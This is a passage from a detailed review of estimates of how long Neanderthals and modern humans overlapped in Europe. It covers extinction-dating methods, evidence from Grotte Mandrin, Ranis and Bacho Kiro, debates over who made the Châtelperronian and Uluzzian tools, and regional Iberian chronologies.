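Subtracting the dates gives an overlap of 1,399 to 2,196 years if the fossils mark the end of the Neanderthals, and 2,375 to 2,855 if the Châtelperronian does. The published range of 1,400 to 2,900 years is the spread of these four best estimates, not a margin of error. Between the 5 percent limits, the overlap could be as long as 5,400 years for the fossils or 6,600 for the Châtelperronian, although the start and end of the overlap are unlikely to both lie at their limits. Leiden University's *Archaeologists come up with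 a more precise estimate* leads with "up to 2,900 years", the figure that depends on Neanderthals having made the Châtelperronian.

The Bayesian boundaries give somewhat shorter overlaps. Their midpoints are about 1,500 years apart for the fossils and 1,700 for the Châtelperronian. Combining the errors as for the continental estimate gives rough ranges of 400 to 2,600 years and 1,000 to 2,400 years, respectively. Djakovic and colleagues conclude that their result independently confirms the Bayesian one. The two methods agree on the start of the Protoaurignacian and on the fossils, but not quite on the end of the Châtelperronian, where both of Djakovic and colleagues' estimates fall more than 240 years after the Bayesian range ends. The two methods also use largely the same measurements, so an error in the dates would affect both results.

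Djakovic and colleagues also infer that the record probably has no large gaps, since the estimated dates fall only slightly outside the range of the dated finds. The inference is sound if finds thinned out in the regular way the method assumes. But if a group of Neanderthals survived for another thousand years in a valley where nobody has dug, the spacing of the known dates would be the same, and so would the estimates.

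The oldest Protoaurignacian dates come from Isturitz, Labeko Koba, Gatzarria, Esquicho-Grapaou and L'Arbreda, all in the south of the study area, while the Châtelperronian dates that overlap with them come from central and northern France. Modern humans may therefore have spread from south to north while Neanderthals still lived further north. If so, the two groups overlapped for less time in any one district than in the region as a whole.

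### Tests against known extinctions

The dodo estimate of 1690 has had a partial test. According to National Geographic's *The dodo is dead, long live the dodo*, historians later pointed to the notebooks of a governor of Mauritius, who mentioned dodos at least twelve times between 1685 and 1688, close to the estimated date. But by then people may have been using the name for another bird, the red rail. The ornithologist Anthony Cheke, quoted in Live Science's *Dodo Tales*, still considers the 1662 sighting the last reliable one.

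Laboratory populations allow a stricter test because researchers can record the extinction. In *Experimentally testing the accuracy of an extinction estimator*, Worsfold, Clements and colleagues used microcosms, small enclosed communities in which species compete until some die out. According to *Experimentally testing an extinction predictor*, they simulated searches that covered a changing share of the habitat, generated sightings from the number of animals present, and compared the predicted and recorded extinctions. Key and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that even five sightings can give good accuracy.

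Saltré and colleagues got much less favourable results. They simulated fossil records of a species that died out 1,000 years ago, with 3 to 100 finds each and realistic dating errors, and tested eight methods on them. The confidence interval from optimal linear estimation contained the true extinction date in fewer than 15 percent of cases, although it was about 3,600 years wide on average. On real Australian fossils, the method correctly classed six living mammals as alive, but also *Diprotodon*, an extinct giant marsupial.

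The microcosm sightings had exact dates, but the dates of the simulated fossils contained errors, which optimal linear estimation in its basic form does not allow for. Some of the simulated records were also far longer than the method is meant for. The Neanderthal record has about as many dates as the microcosm records, but their quality is closer to that of the simulated ones, so there is little reason to trust the nominal 5 percent limits.

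Resampling does not fully account for dating error. It draws ages evenly from each calibrated range, although ages near the middle are usually more likely than those at the edges. It also adds random scatter to measurements that already contain some, which tends to make the first dates earlier and the last dates later. In the Protoaurignacian and Neanderthal models, resampling moved each estimate outwards by about 400 years and lengthened the overlap based on fossils from 1,399 to 2,196 years, though part of that increase is probably an effect of the procedure.

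### Small samples and uneven searching

McCrea, Cheale and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring species extinction from sighting data*, report that most researchers use the last five to ten sightings. The Weibull result may no longer apply if they use too many, and the estimate has little power if they use too few. With three dates, S in the formula for the limit is almost exactly 1, so the limit for three sites spread over 1,000 years can be hundreds of thousands of years after the last site.

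Losing a few dates at random may affect the estimate itself less. In an example from Key and colleagues, the latest of ten finds is 1,000 years old, and the estimated end is 965 years ago. Removing five finds at random, but keeping the latest, moves the estimate only to 957. Clustering more finds near the end moves it to 989, and thinning them out there moves it to 942. The French and Spanish models each use eight to ten dates, which is an acceptable number, but not all of the dates are independent. The five hydroxyproline dates, for example, come from only three Belgian caves.

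The method also assumes that people searched for finds fairly steadily and never stopped. Key and colleagues think this matters less in archaeology, because the periods that yield finds depend more on geology and preservation than on excavators' choices. But preservation can be just as uneven, and they accept that regional differences in fieldwork can bias the record. None of the eight methods that Saltré and colleagues tested corrects for some places being sampled more than others. The strict sample rules in the French and Spanish study add another bias, because they exclude every site where collagen has not survived. If the last Neanderthals lived mainly in such places, the estimated date of their disappearance is too early.

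Optimal linear estimation assumes that people usually persisted after the last known find, so it would date an abrupt disappearance too late. If modern humans displaced a region's last Neanderthals within a generation or two, a method that assumes a constant rate of finds up to the end may be more suitable. McCrea and colleagues warn that sighting data alone cannot show which assumption is right.

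### Misread layers and contaminated dates

One wrong date at the end of a series can distort an estimate more than several missing ones, because the youngest date (or the oldest, for an arrival) has the most weight. Djakovic and colleagues left out the oldest Protoaurignacian date from Isturitz because it came from less than a milligram of collagen and the deposit was unclear. They also left out two dates on antler points from Trou de la Mère Clochette, because the points may not be Protoaurignacian. Both decisions were reasonable, but the estimates depend heavily on such judgements about a few objects.

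Similar doubts affect the Châtelperronian end of the overlap. *Stone tools in shifting sands* reports that the link between Neanderthal bones and Châtelperronian tools at Saint-Césaire may be unreliable, and that a fragment of a modern human pelvis has been found among the Neanderthal remains at the Grotte du Renne. The estimate based on directly dated Neanderthals, 1,400 to 2,200 years, is safer than the range of 1,400 to 2,900 because it does not depend on who made the tools or which layer a bone came from.

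The method is still vulnerable to contamination. Suppose the youngest date in the first invented set of sites is 1,000 years too young, at 40,000 cal BP instead of 41,000. Contamination with less than 0.2 percent modern carbon would be enough to cause this. The wrong date also looks isolated from the others, so v drops from 1.0 to 0.3 and the method adds a long tail. The estimated end moves from 40,800 to about 38,200 cal BP, so a 1,000-year error in one date shifts the estimate by about 2,600 years. The 5 percent limit moves from 39,500 to about 28,400 cal BP.

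Revised fossil ages have changed one well-known result, the extinction date of the giant shark megalodon. Pimiento and Clements (2014), in *When Did Carcharocles megalodon Become Extinct?*, applied the method to 42 fossil finds and obtained a most likely date of 2.6 million years ago. Half of their 10,000 resampled results were later than that, and six were in the future. *The Early Pliocene extinction of the mega-toothed shark Otodus megalodon* checked the age of every fossil, repeated the analysis with nearly the same code, and put the extinction about a million years earlier.

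The dates for the French Neanderthals could change in a similar way. Since hydroxyproline dating gave older ages for the Belgian fossils, the French ones have been among the latest directly dated Neanderthals. Their dates come from ultrafiltered collagen, and ultrafiltration failed to remove all the younger carbon from a vertebra found at Spy. Djakovic and colleagues accept that dating purer samples may change these ages. Collagen from the Protoaurignacian bones was treated the same way, so both ends of the estimated overlap could move.

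## When modern humans arrived, and who made the tools

Estimates of the overlap in Europe differ by more than 10,000 years, mainly because researchers start counting from different arrivals. The earliest possible evidence of modern humans there is a child's tooth from southern France, about 54,000 years old. Bones from Germany and Bulgaria date from about 47,500 to 43,000 years ago, and lasting settlement of western Europe began about 42,000 years ago. Other proposed start dates depend on tools, and archaeologists still disagree about who made them.

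### A milk tooth at Grotte Mandrin

Archaeologists have been digging since 1990 at Grotte Mandrin, a rock shelter above the Rhône in Mediterranean France. According to *Neanderthals and humans agreed about one thing* (2022), the mistral wind carries river sand into the shelter, preserving its contents exceptionally well.

In *Modern human incursion into Neanderthal territories 54,000 years ago at Mandrin, France*, Slimak, Zanolli and colleagues (2022) describe nine whole or partial teeth from at least seven people. They attribute eight, from layers C, D, F and G, to Neanderthals. The ninth, the crown of a child's upper milk molar, came from layer E, which lies between D and F.

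The team first looked for DNA in six horse teeth from the shelter. The DNA was so poorly preserved that they decided not to drill into the human teeth, and they identified the molar by its shape instead. They scanned it with X-rays and compared the surface where the enamel meets the dentine, which differs between Neanderthals and modern humans. Chewing had worn away the tips of the dentine, so the team rebuilt them in three ways, one modelled on Neanderthal teeth. All three versions fell among modern humans of the last ice age and outside the Neanderthal range. A comparison limited to a part of the tooth that needed no rebuilding gave the same result.

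Radiocarbon could not date layer E, because every sample from it and from the layers below was near or beyond the method's limit. The layer's age, 56,800 to 51,700 years at 95 percent probability, comes from a Bayesian model that combines luminescence dates with the order of the layers. The range is 69,150 to 55,850 years for layer F below and 54,950 to 50,050 years for layer D above. Both ranges overlap with layer E's, so the order of the three occupations is established by the position of the layers rather than by the dates.

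Layer E also contained an unusual industry, the Neronian, with many small, standardised stone points, some only a centimetre long. Slimak and colleagues found that its makers used the same technique as the people of Ksar Akil in Lebanon, where most specialists credit the tools to modern humans. The cross-sections of the points from the two sites did not differ significantly. But the published dates for the Ksar Akil layers, which are disputed, are roughly 10,000 to 15,000 years younger than Mandrin's. *Arrow heads at Obi-Rakhmat (Uzbekistan) 80 ka ago?* (Plisson, Kharevich and colleagues, 2025) describes similar points about 25,000 years older than Mandrin's. The only human remains from Obi-Rakhmat belong to a child with Neanderthal-like teeth and a skull that specialists cannot classify with confidence.

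The case for modern humans at Mandrin therefore depends on the molar. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Slimak as acknowledging, "We've only got a single tooth at the moment." Ancient Origins' *French Rock Shelter Changes Story of Neanderthals and Sapiens In Europe* reports that William Banks, an archaeologist at the University of Bordeaux, found the evidence "less than convincing" and that Sahra Talamo wanted the tooth dated directly. Radiocarbon could not confirm an age of 54,000 years, but it could show whether the tooth had slipped down from the shelter's Protoaurignacian layer, which is about 42,000 years old. Such a slip seems unlikely, because the tooth would have had to pass through several layers of Neanderthal occupation.

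### Soot on the shelter wall

Vandevelde, Brochier and colleagues (2017), in *Establishment of occupation chronicles in Grotte Mandrin using sooted concretions*, used soot to estimate how soon one group followed the other. Each fire left a film of soot on the cave wall, and a thin coat of carbonate covered it within months. Later fires added more films. Pieces of the wall eventually flaked off and fell into the layer then forming. In cross-section under a microscope, the films look like a barcode. By matching the patterns on ten fragments per layer, the team counted at least 21 visits for layer F and at least 18 for layer E.

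Some fragments from layer E also carry soot from the time of layer F. On these, the carbonate between the last soot film assigned to the Mousterian and the first assigned to the Neronian is only as thick as the carbonate between the first two Neronian visits. The team concluded that a few seasons or a few years separated the two groups. It found a similarly short gap about 10,000 years later, between the last Mousterian visit to the shelter and the first Protoaurignacian one.

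In 2017 the researchers did not know whether each pair of light and dark carbonate bands represented one year or as many as ten. Vandevelde reports in *There is no soot without fire !* (2022) that later tests indicated the pairs are annual, which reduced the estimated gap between the last Neanderthals and the first modern humans to one year.

The evidence favours a short gap but does not prove that it lasted one year. Soot does not show who lit a fire, so the team assigned a soot film to the Mousterian if it also appeared on fragments from layer F. No new films form on a fragment after it falls, so if Neanderthals came back after the last of the sampled layer F fragments had fallen, the team would count their soot as Neronian, and the thin band would separate two Neanderthal visits. A long absence higher in the sequence should still appear as thick carbonate without soot, but only if the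 carbonate kept growing, which depends on rainfall.

The modern humans stayed for about 40 years, according to Ancient Origins, citing The New York Times. Neanderthals then used the shelter, on and off, for roughly another 12,000 years. One of the last was an adult nicknamed Thorin, whose teeth Fuchs, García-Tabernero and colleagues (2024) describe in *The dentition of a new adult Neanderthal individual from Grotte Mandrin, France*.

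### Ranis and Bacho Kiro

The next oldest modern humans lived much further north. In the 1930s, excavators at the Ilsenhöhle, a cave at Ranis in central Germany, found long stone points, some of them leaf-shaped. These belong to the Lincombian–Ranisian–Jerzmanowician (LRJ), an industry named after sites in England, Germany and Poland. Many archaeologists credited it to Neanderthals, and in 2022 Djakovic and colleagues still listed it among the industries Neanderthals might have made.

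A new excavation from 2016 to 2022 reached the same layers. Researchers identified 13 human fragments among the new finds and the stored bones from the 1930s. Many were too broken to recognise by eye, so they used a chemical test of collagen, which differs slightly between kinds of animal. The test cannot distinguish Neanderthals from modern humans, but mitochondrial DNA showed that the Ranis people were modern humans. Radiocarbon dates on the bones themselves go back to about 47,500 years ago. At Ranis, at least, early modern humans produced an industry once attributed to late Neanderthals.

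Researchers used the same combination of collagen and DNA at Bacho Kiro, a cave in Bulgaria. Bard and colleagues compared the oldest human bone from the cave with the Saint-Césaire Neanderthal. Talamo and colleagues list four directly dated modern humans from Bacho Kiro. At 95 percent probability, the oldest lived between 45,930 and 44,420 cal BP and the youngest between 43,930 and 42,580. These dates were measured on the human bones, so they would be valid even if the layers had been disturbed.

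All four bones came from a layer only 5 to 8 centimetres thick. Talamo and colleagues divide the dates from this layer into three clusters, averaging about 41,650, 40,620 and 39,290 radiocarbon years, and suggest that people occupied the cave two or three separate times. They found statistically significant differences between the clusters, but this is weak evidence for separate occupations because they had already sorted the dates by age, and groups formed that way will usually differ. The original model of the site also excluded most of the youngest dates as outliers. Modern humans were certainly at Bacho Kiro, but it is less clear whether they stayed for one long period or came back after long absences.

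### Settlements that left no lasting descendants

Djakovic and colleagues describe the migration that brought people to Bacho Kiro as possibly "unsuccessful", because it made no visible genetic contribution to present-day Europeans. Genomes from Oase in Romania and Zlatý kůň in the Czech Republic also show no continuity with later Europeans, as Gicqueau, Schuh and colleagues (2023) note in *Anatomically modern human in the Châtelperronian hominin collection*. The people of Ranis belonged to the same population as the woman from Zlatý kůň.

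Geneticists have no DNA from the modern humans who settled at Mandrin. Archaeologists infer that the settlement failed because they have evidence that Neanderthals returned to the shelter, and because they have found no other trace of modern humans in France for about 12,000 years after the Neronian ended. The settlers may have died out, moved away or joined Neanderthal groups. Even at sites with DNA, a missing genetic legacy does not mean that everyone died, because later, larger migrations could have diluted a small population's contribution until geneticists could no longer detect it.

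Whether the overlap should be counted from such visits depends on the purpose of the estimate. A group that stayed for 40 years could have met Neanderthals, had children with them or passed on diseases, so anyone studying first contact should count from Mandrin. But Mandrin is a poor starting point for estimating how long Neanderthals withstood competition from settled neighbours. If the last Neanderthals died 40,000 years ago, the interval is 14,000 years, and the known stay at Mandrin covers only 0.3 percent of it.

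The modern human bones from Ranis and Bacho Kiro are stronger evidence. They date from about 47,500 to 42,600 years ago, so modern humans may have lived somewhere in Europe for most of those nearly 5,000 years, even if no single group lasted. The overlap in Europe as a whole could therefore be counted from the earliest of these bones, but that start date would not be justified for France or Spain, where nobody has found securely dated modern human bones from that period.

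### The Cavallo teeth and the Uluzzian

In Italy, the date when modern humans arrived depends on two milk molars that excavators found at Grotta del Cavallo in the 1960s, in layers with Uluzzian tools. Specialists long regarded the teeth as Neanderthal. In 2011, anthropologists measured the outline of the crowns and the thickness of the enamel and reclassified both teeth as modern human. If the teeth belong with the tools, modern humans made the Uluzzian tools at Cavallo.

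Nobody has dated the teeth directly. The age of their layer, 45,010 to 43,380 cal BP, comes from shell beads, and *Neandertal Demise* lists these dates among those that some specialists consider controversial. *Analysis of Site Formation and Assemblage Integrity* concludes that the position of the teeth is too uncertain to show who made the Uluzzian, so it relies on an indirect argument. Zilhão and colleagues assume that Neanderthals and modern humans lived in separate territories and that modern humans spread from east to west. The oldest modern human they accept, from Oase, may be no older than 41,400 years. Neanderthals still lived across the Alps and the Adriatic 45,000 years ago, so on these assumptions the people of Italy at that time must also have been Neanderthals.

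The bones from Bacho Kiro and Ranis have since undermined this argument. They show that modern humans were in Bulgaria and north of the Alps by 45,000 years ago, so they could also have been in Italy. But the objection that Cavallo's layers were disturbed still stands, so the teeth may not be as old as the tools.

Most recent studies favour modern humans as the makers of Uluzzian tools. *Buca della Iena and Grotta del Capriolo* links the Uluzzian to an early dispersal of *Homo sapiens*. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* (2026) compares small Uluzzian crescents, some of which served as arrow tips, with tools from Africa. However, it calls the link between the Uluzzian and modern humans somewhat controversial.

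Resemblances between tools are weak evidence of who made them. *Turquie : Néandertal et Homo sapiens passent, les traditions demeurent* (Christian, 2026) reports new research at Üçağızlı II, a cave in southern Turkey. The two lower layers, from about 77,000 to 59,000 years ago, contain Neanderthal fossils, and the upper layer, from about 59,000 to 47,000 years ago, contains modern human fossils. Yet the excavators found no clear cultural break between the Neanderthal and modern human layers.

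Researchers disagree less about who made the Protoaurignacian. Two milk incisors from northern Italy link this industry to modern humans, one from Riparo Bombrini by its enamel thickness and one from Fumane by its mitochondrial DNA. At Mandrin, the industry begins between 44,000 and 41,550 cal BP, which fits the estimate that it began about 42,500 cal BP across France and northern Spain.

### Neanderthal bones and Châtelperronian tools

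For decades, the usual attribution of the Châtelperronian to Neanderthals relied on two French sites. At Saint-Césaire, excavators found a Neanderthal skeleton in 1979 in a layer they assigned to the Châtelperronian. In *No Reliable Evidence for a Neanderthal-Châtelperronian Association at La Roche-à-Pierrot, Saint-Césaire*, Gravina and colleagues (2018) re-examined the stone tools and found only a few Châtelperronian pieces. The large majority were Middle Palaeolithic, the broader category that includes the Mousterian.

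Their result means the skeleton can no longer be tied to the industry, but it does not change the skeleton's own radiocarbon date. If the skeleton belongs with the older-looking tools, some Neanderthals in western France may still have been making Mousterian tools about 41,000 years ago, well after the Châtelperronian had begun. The layer is too mixed to show which tools the skeleton belongs with.

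That leaves the Grotte du Renne as the only site with human remains from Châtelperronian layers. André Leroi-Gourhan excavated the cave between 1949 and 1963 and found three such layers, numbered X, IX and VIII from the bottom up. They lie above a Mousterian layer and below an Aurignacian one. According to Gicqueau and colleagues, specialists have identified 64 human pieces in the three layers, and 38 of these pieces have Neanderthal features. Most of the evidence for Neanderthals is the shape of the teeth, but an ear bone also has the Neanderthal form, and two skull fragments contain Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA. One of these fragments has been directly dated to 42,335 to 40,680 cal BP.

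Critics reply that the association is accidental. They argue that Neanderthal bones moved up from the Mousterian layer, while ornaments and bone tools moved down from the layers that modern humans left. Scattered radiocarbon dates from the cave gave this argument some support.

Three findings count against large-scale mixing. A study of the excavation notebooks and of broken pieces that fit together found that objects had moved mostly within layers, not between them. The bone counts also don't fit upward movement, since the Châtelperronian layers contain 38 Neanderthal pieces and the Mousterian layer, their supposed source, contains only six. At the nearby Grotte du Bison, by contrast, the late Mousterian has 50 and the Châtelperronian none. Finally, the dated skull fragment is younger than the Mousterian layers, which ended about 44,500 years ago, so it cannot have come from them. This last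 finding is the strongest, although it applies to only one of the 38 pieces.

In *The Reality of Neandertal Symbolic Behavior at the Grotte du Renne*, Caron and colleagues (2011) also defended Neanderthal authorship by arguing that the Châtelperronian began many millennia before the first modern humans reached Europe. Later discoveries have overturned this argument. Djakovic and colleagues date the start of the Châtelperronian to between 45,343 and 44,248 cal BP, by which time modern humans had already reached Ranis.

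The tools resemble those of both modern humans and Neanderthals. Like the Protoaurignacian, the Châtelperronian consists largely of blades, and Slimak, in *The three waves* (2023), attributes it to a second wave of modern humans from the eastern Mediterranean. Other archaeologists trace it to a late Mousterian tradition that covered much the same part of France and also included tools with a blunted edge. If they are right, Neanderthals developed it, perhaps after contact with modern humans.

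### A newborn's hip bone

In 2019, a new inventory of the human remains from the Grotte du Renne drew attention to a newborn's hip bone. It came from the base of the Châtelperronian sequence, in a sublayer that also held 11 Neanderthal remains. Gicqueau and colleagues compared its three-dimensional shape with the hip bones of two Neanderthal newborns, from Le Moustier in France and Mezmaiskaya in the Caucasus, and of 32 recent babies from Sudan and France. In the Neanderthals, the area that forms the hip socket faces further back, and the rear of the bone curves inwards. The Grotte du Renne bone differs from the Neanderthal bones in both respects.

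The hip bone also falls slightly outside the range of the recent babies, which the team explains by assigning it to an early modern human lineage that no longer exists. The identification is reasonable, but the team had only two Neanderthal newborn skeletons for comparison, too few to show how much Neanderthal newborns varied. One was damaged, so the researchers had to estimate its missing parts. Nobody has found a newborn's hip bone from the Protoaurignacian or Aurignacian to compare it with. The bone has no direct date because it is very thin and curators had treated it after excavation.

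Gicqueau and colleagues consider several explanations. People or large carnivores may have moved the bone down from the Aurignacian layer above. If it is in its original place, either Neanderthals and modern humans lived together in the groups that made the Châtelperronian tools, or separate groups of each used the cave in turn and made the same tools. The team thinks it unlikely that modern humans alone made them, because all the Neanderthal bones would then have to come from other layers.

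They think the bone most probably dates from between 45,000 and 41,000 years ago. But a single bone three centimetres long could easily have moved, and moving it would have taken far less disturbance than moving 38 Neanderthal pieces. Until someone dates it, the bone is a reason to doubt that Neanderthals alone made the Châtelperronian, but it is not good evidence that modern humans did. The question was still open in December 2025, when *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, which modelled the transition in Spain and Portugal by computer, assigned the industry to Neanderthals. Including Châtelperronian sites did not change the model's main results.

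### How one reassignment changes the overlap

The table compares the alternatives for France and northern Spain, using the Bayesian boundaries calculated by Djakovic and colleagues. It uses the midpoint of each range, rounded to the nearest century. The second row assumes that the Mousterian ended when the Châtelperronian began, as it did at the Grotte du Renne.

| Makers of the Châtelperronian | Modern humans arrive (cal BP) | Neanderthals disappear (cal BP) | Overlap (years) |
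|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | 42,300 (first Protoaurignacian) | 40,600 (last Châtelperronian) | 1,700 |
| Modern humans, with Neanderthals dated by their tools | 44,800 (first Châtelperronian) | 44,800 (last Mousterian) | 0 |
| Modern humans, with Neanderthals dated by their bones | 44,800 (first Châtelperronian) | 40,800 (last directly dated Neanderthals) | 4,000 |
| Both | as early as 44,800 | 40,600 (last Châtelperronian) | up to 4,200 |

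Crediting the Châtelperronian to modern humans removes the overlap if the last Mousterian tools mark the last Neanderthals. If directly dated bones mark them instead, the overlap more than doubles, to 4,000 years. The bones are the better guide. Three French Neanderthals, from Saint-Césaire, La Ferrassie and the Grotte du Renne, have direct dates between about 42,400 and 40,000 cal BP, so Neanderthals cannot have disappeared 44,800 years ago unless all three dates are badly wrong. An overlap of zero would also require every Mousterian layer in the region to be at least 44,800 years old, but the Mousterian at Abric Romaní in northern Spain continued after that date.

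In Italy, the question of who made the Uluzzian tools affects when the overlap happened more than how long it lasted. If modern humans made them, they arrived about 44,200 years ago, based on the Cavallo shells. The late Mousterian generally ends there about 42,000 years ago, so the overlap lasted some 2,200 years. If Neanderthals made them, modern humans arrived with the Protoaurignacian about 42,000 years ago, and Neanderthals lasted until the Uluzzian ended about 40,000 years ago, an overlap of about 2,000 years.

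## Where Neanderthals disappeared early and where they may have lasted

Estimates of the overlap also depend on the region. On current dates, Neanderthals disappeared from the north coast of Spain about 45,000 years ago and from the far south more than 9,000 years later. Some of that difference is probably real, but two common problems with the evidence would produce a similar pattern. Contamination with younger carbon makes old bones look more recent, so Neanderthals seem to have survived later than they did. If nobody has found the last camps in a region, its Neanderthals seem to have disappeared earlier than they did. The reliability of a regional date therefore depends on the quality of the laboratory work and on how thoroughly people have searched for later sites.

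### Northern Spain

The best-dated early disappearance is in Cantabrian Spain, the strip between the mountains and the Bay of Biscay. Marín-Arroyo, Rios-Garaizar and colleagues (2018), in *Chronological reassessment of the Middle to Upper Paleolithic transition*, obtained 46 new radiocarbon dates from 13 sites there. They chose bones that people had cut or broken, and the Oxford laboratory ultrafiltered the collagen. The team combined the 30 new dates they considered valid with 61 earlier ones to model when each industry began and ended.

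In Cantabrian Spain, the Mousterian ended between 47,900 and 45,100 cal BP. The Châtelperronian lasted from about 42,600 to 41,500 cal BP, and the Aurignacian began between 43,300 and 40,500 cal BP. The region therefore seems to have been empty, or nearly so, for 2,700 to 5,800 years after the last Mousterian, with a median of about 4,400. If Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian, they must have come back, and Marín-Arroyo and colleagues suggest that they moved in from southwestern France, perhaps under pressure from modern humans. If modern humans made it, the two populations never met in the region.

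Even if Neanderthals did return, the evidence that they overlapped with modern humans there is weak. The abstract gives a coexistence of less than 1,000 years, but the model's median overlap between the Châtelperronian and the Aurignacian is only 90 years, with a 95 percent range from a 1,750-year overlap to a 1,400-year gap. Only one Châtelperronian layer in the region, at Labeko Koba, has ultrafiltered dates. The early start of the Aurignacian depends on a single date from El Castillo, 38,600 ± 1,000 radiocarbon years. Without that date, the Aurignacian begins about 1,200 years later and the overlap probably disappears.

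The gap before the Châtelperronian has more support, because the latest Mousterian dates from Amalda agree with those from Esquilleu, La Güelga, Morín, El Mirón and Arrillor. If the gap isn't real, people kept making Mousterian tools in the region for thousands of years without leaving a datable layer at any of these caves. That is possible, and Marín-Arroyo and colleagues accept that the missing sites may be undiscovered. They sampled three Mousterian layers, but only Amalda gave usable dates. The bones from Axlor were too old for radiocarbon dating, and those from Llonín failed to give a date.

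The project also shows how easily a site can be mistaken for a late Neanderthal refuge. Thirteen of the 46 dates were younger than the industry that excavators had assigned to the layer. Bones from the supposedly Aurignacian layers of El Otero were only 10,000 to 15,000 radiocarbon years old. One bone from the Mousterian layer at Amalda dated to about 28,000 radiocarbon years, probably because it had slipped down from the layer above. Without other dates from the cave, researchers could have taken that bone as evidence that Neanderthals survived in the Basque Country as late as was once claimed for Gibraltar.

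### Three methods and four zones

In *Ecosystem productivity affected the spatiotemporal disappearance of Neanderthals in Iberia*, Vidal-Cordasco, Ocio and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to the whole peninsula. They collected 363 dates from 69 sites, calibrated the radiocarbon dates with IntCal20, and divided Iberia into four zones by climate and vegetation. They estimated when each industry started and ended using Bayesian models and optimal linear estimation. As a third check, they added up the probability distributions of all the dated layers to see when each industry became rarer.

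The table gives their best estimates in cal BP. The columns for optimal linear estimation (OLE) use the resampled version.

| Zone | Mousterian ends, Bayesian | Mousterian ends, OLE | Aurignacian begins, Bayesian | Aurignacian begins, OLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North coast and Pyrenees | 45,040 | 44,560 | 42,560 | 45,930 |
| Northern plateau and Iberian mountains | 41,950 | 41,310 | none found | none found |
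| Cooler Mediterranean zone | 41,310 | 40,860 | 41,980 | 42,930 |
| Warm southern and coastal zone | 35,680 | 34,960 | 41,890 | 41,400 |

In northern Spain, Bayesian models now put the gap between the last Mousterian and the first Châtelperronian at about 2,700 years, down from 4,400. Part of the change probably comes from the new calibration curve. Optimal linear estimation removes the gap, since it puts the first Aurignacian almost 1,400 years before the last Mousterian. That result deserves little weight because resampling tends to push start dates back. For the Châtelperronian, which has fewer than ten dates, it gives a start of 48,270 cal BP, about 6,000 years before the Bayesian estimate. A gap is therefore likely, but nobody knows its length to within a thousand years.

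The methods agree much better on when the Mousterian ended. The Bayesian range is 47,080 to 44,060 cal BP on the north coast and 41,880 to 40,800 cal BP in the cooler Mediterranean zone. These ranges are more than 2,000 years apart, and those from optimal linear estimation are almost as far apart. Neanderthals therefore probably disappeared from the north coast well before they disappeared from Catalonia, where the Mousterian at Abric Romaní and L'Arbreda lasted until shortly before 42,000 cal BP. Contamination with younger carbon could explain the gap only if it made up about half a percent of the carbon in the latest Mediterranean samples and was absent from the northern ones, which would be a large coincidence across several sites.

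Climate may explain the difference. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues simulated plant growth around each site and estimated from it how many grazing animals the land could feed. At the start of the cold phase in which the northern Mousterian disappeared, plant growth on the north coast fell by a third and the total mass of herbivores by 45 percent. In the warm southern zone, plant growth was the same in cold phases as in mild ones. Animals of 10 to 100 kilograms, an important part of the diet of both Neanderthals and modern humans, declined by only 3 percent in the south, compared with almost 30 percent in the north.

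According to the paper, this does not prove that hunger killed the northern Neanderthals. Plenty of food in a southern refuge is also not evidence that anyone was living there 36,000 years ago. That claim depends on the dates from the southern sites being right.

### Gorham's Cave, Cueva Antón and the far south

The Bayesian dates for the warm southern zone imply that Neanderthals and modern humans shared it for about 6,200 years, the longest regional overlap proposed for Iberia on recent evidence. The agreement between the methods doesn't independently support this overlap, because they use the same measurements. The date of around 35,700 cal BP for the end of the Mousterian depends on a few young dates, in a region where Wood and colleagues found that most sites had no datable collagen.

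Gorham's Cave in Gibraltar is the most extreme case, with charcoal dates between 32,000 and 24,000 radiocarbon years. Contamination alone does not easily explain the youngest dates. If the charcoal were 40,000 radiocarbon years old, 1.2 percent modern carbon would make it date to 32,000 and 4.4 percent to 24,000. Charcoal from later fires that had moved down into the Mousterian layer would also give dates that are too young, even if it were uncontaminated.

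Supporters of late survival argue that Gibraltar was an unusually good place to live. According to *Variation in Lithic Technological Strategies among the Neanderthals of Gibraltar* (2013), Gibraltar's reptiles and amphibians show no sign of prolonged cold, and Neanderthals there ate red deer, ibex, rabbits, seals, dolphins, birds, shellfish and pine nuts. Low sea levels also exposed new land in front of the caves. But the same study says that southern Neanderthals' habitats were breaking up in this period, with coastal groups cut off from those in the uplands.

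The main objection to Neanderthals surviving this late at Gibraltar is their isolation. *Pego do Diabo (Loures, Portugal)* (2010) dates a later phase of the Aurignacian to about 36,000 cal BP and places it around the whole coast of the Iberian Peninsula. Any Neanderthals who remained at Gibraltar until 32,000 to 28,000 cal BP would then have lived for thousands of years surrounded by modern humans. To find partners outside their own families, they would have needed a network of at least several hundred people. Hunter-gatherers live at such low densities that a network of this size needs tens of thousands of square kilometres. For example, at one person per 100 square kilometres, 300 people would occupy 30,000 square kilometres.

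The objection is persuasive against survival until 28,000 cal BP, because it does not depend on the quality of the charcoal. It does not count against survival until about 37,000 cal BP, when Neanderthals might still have lived in much of the south. The last Mousterian at Cueva Antón in Murcia dates to about that time, and it is the only late site that Wood and colleagues accepted as possible. Zilhão and colleagues regard Murcia as evidence that Neanderthals survived several thousand years longer there than farther north. Sima de las Palomas, also in Murcia, has Neanderthal remains and burned animal bones with dates of about 42,000 and 38,400 years, but the reliability of these dates is disputed.

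Cueva Antón is the best evidence for a late Neanderthal refuge in southern Iberia, but one cave can't establish when Neanderthals disappeared from the whole region. Gorham's Cave adds little evidence. Reliable dates haven't shown that Neanderthals disappeared early from southern Iberia either.

### Modern humans in the south and west

João Zilhão explains the late survival of Neanderthals with the "Ebro frontier", the idea that modern humans stopped for thousands of years near the Ebro river in northeastern Spain while Neanderthals remained to the south. Evidence that modern humans were south of the river during that time would undermine this idea. The two main candidate sites for such evidence are Bajondillo, a cave on the coast near Málaga, and Lapa do Picareiro in central Portugal.

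At Lapa do Picareiro, the excavators date an early Aurignacian occupation to between 41,100 and 38,100 cal BP. Zilhão and others reject this. In *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, Shao and colleagues accept that the stone tools, fewer than 50 pieces, can be Aurignacian, but point out that the early dates come from the lower edge of the tool layer or from below it, so the dated bones may be older than the tools. They left Bajondillo out of their calculations because its attribution was too uncertain.

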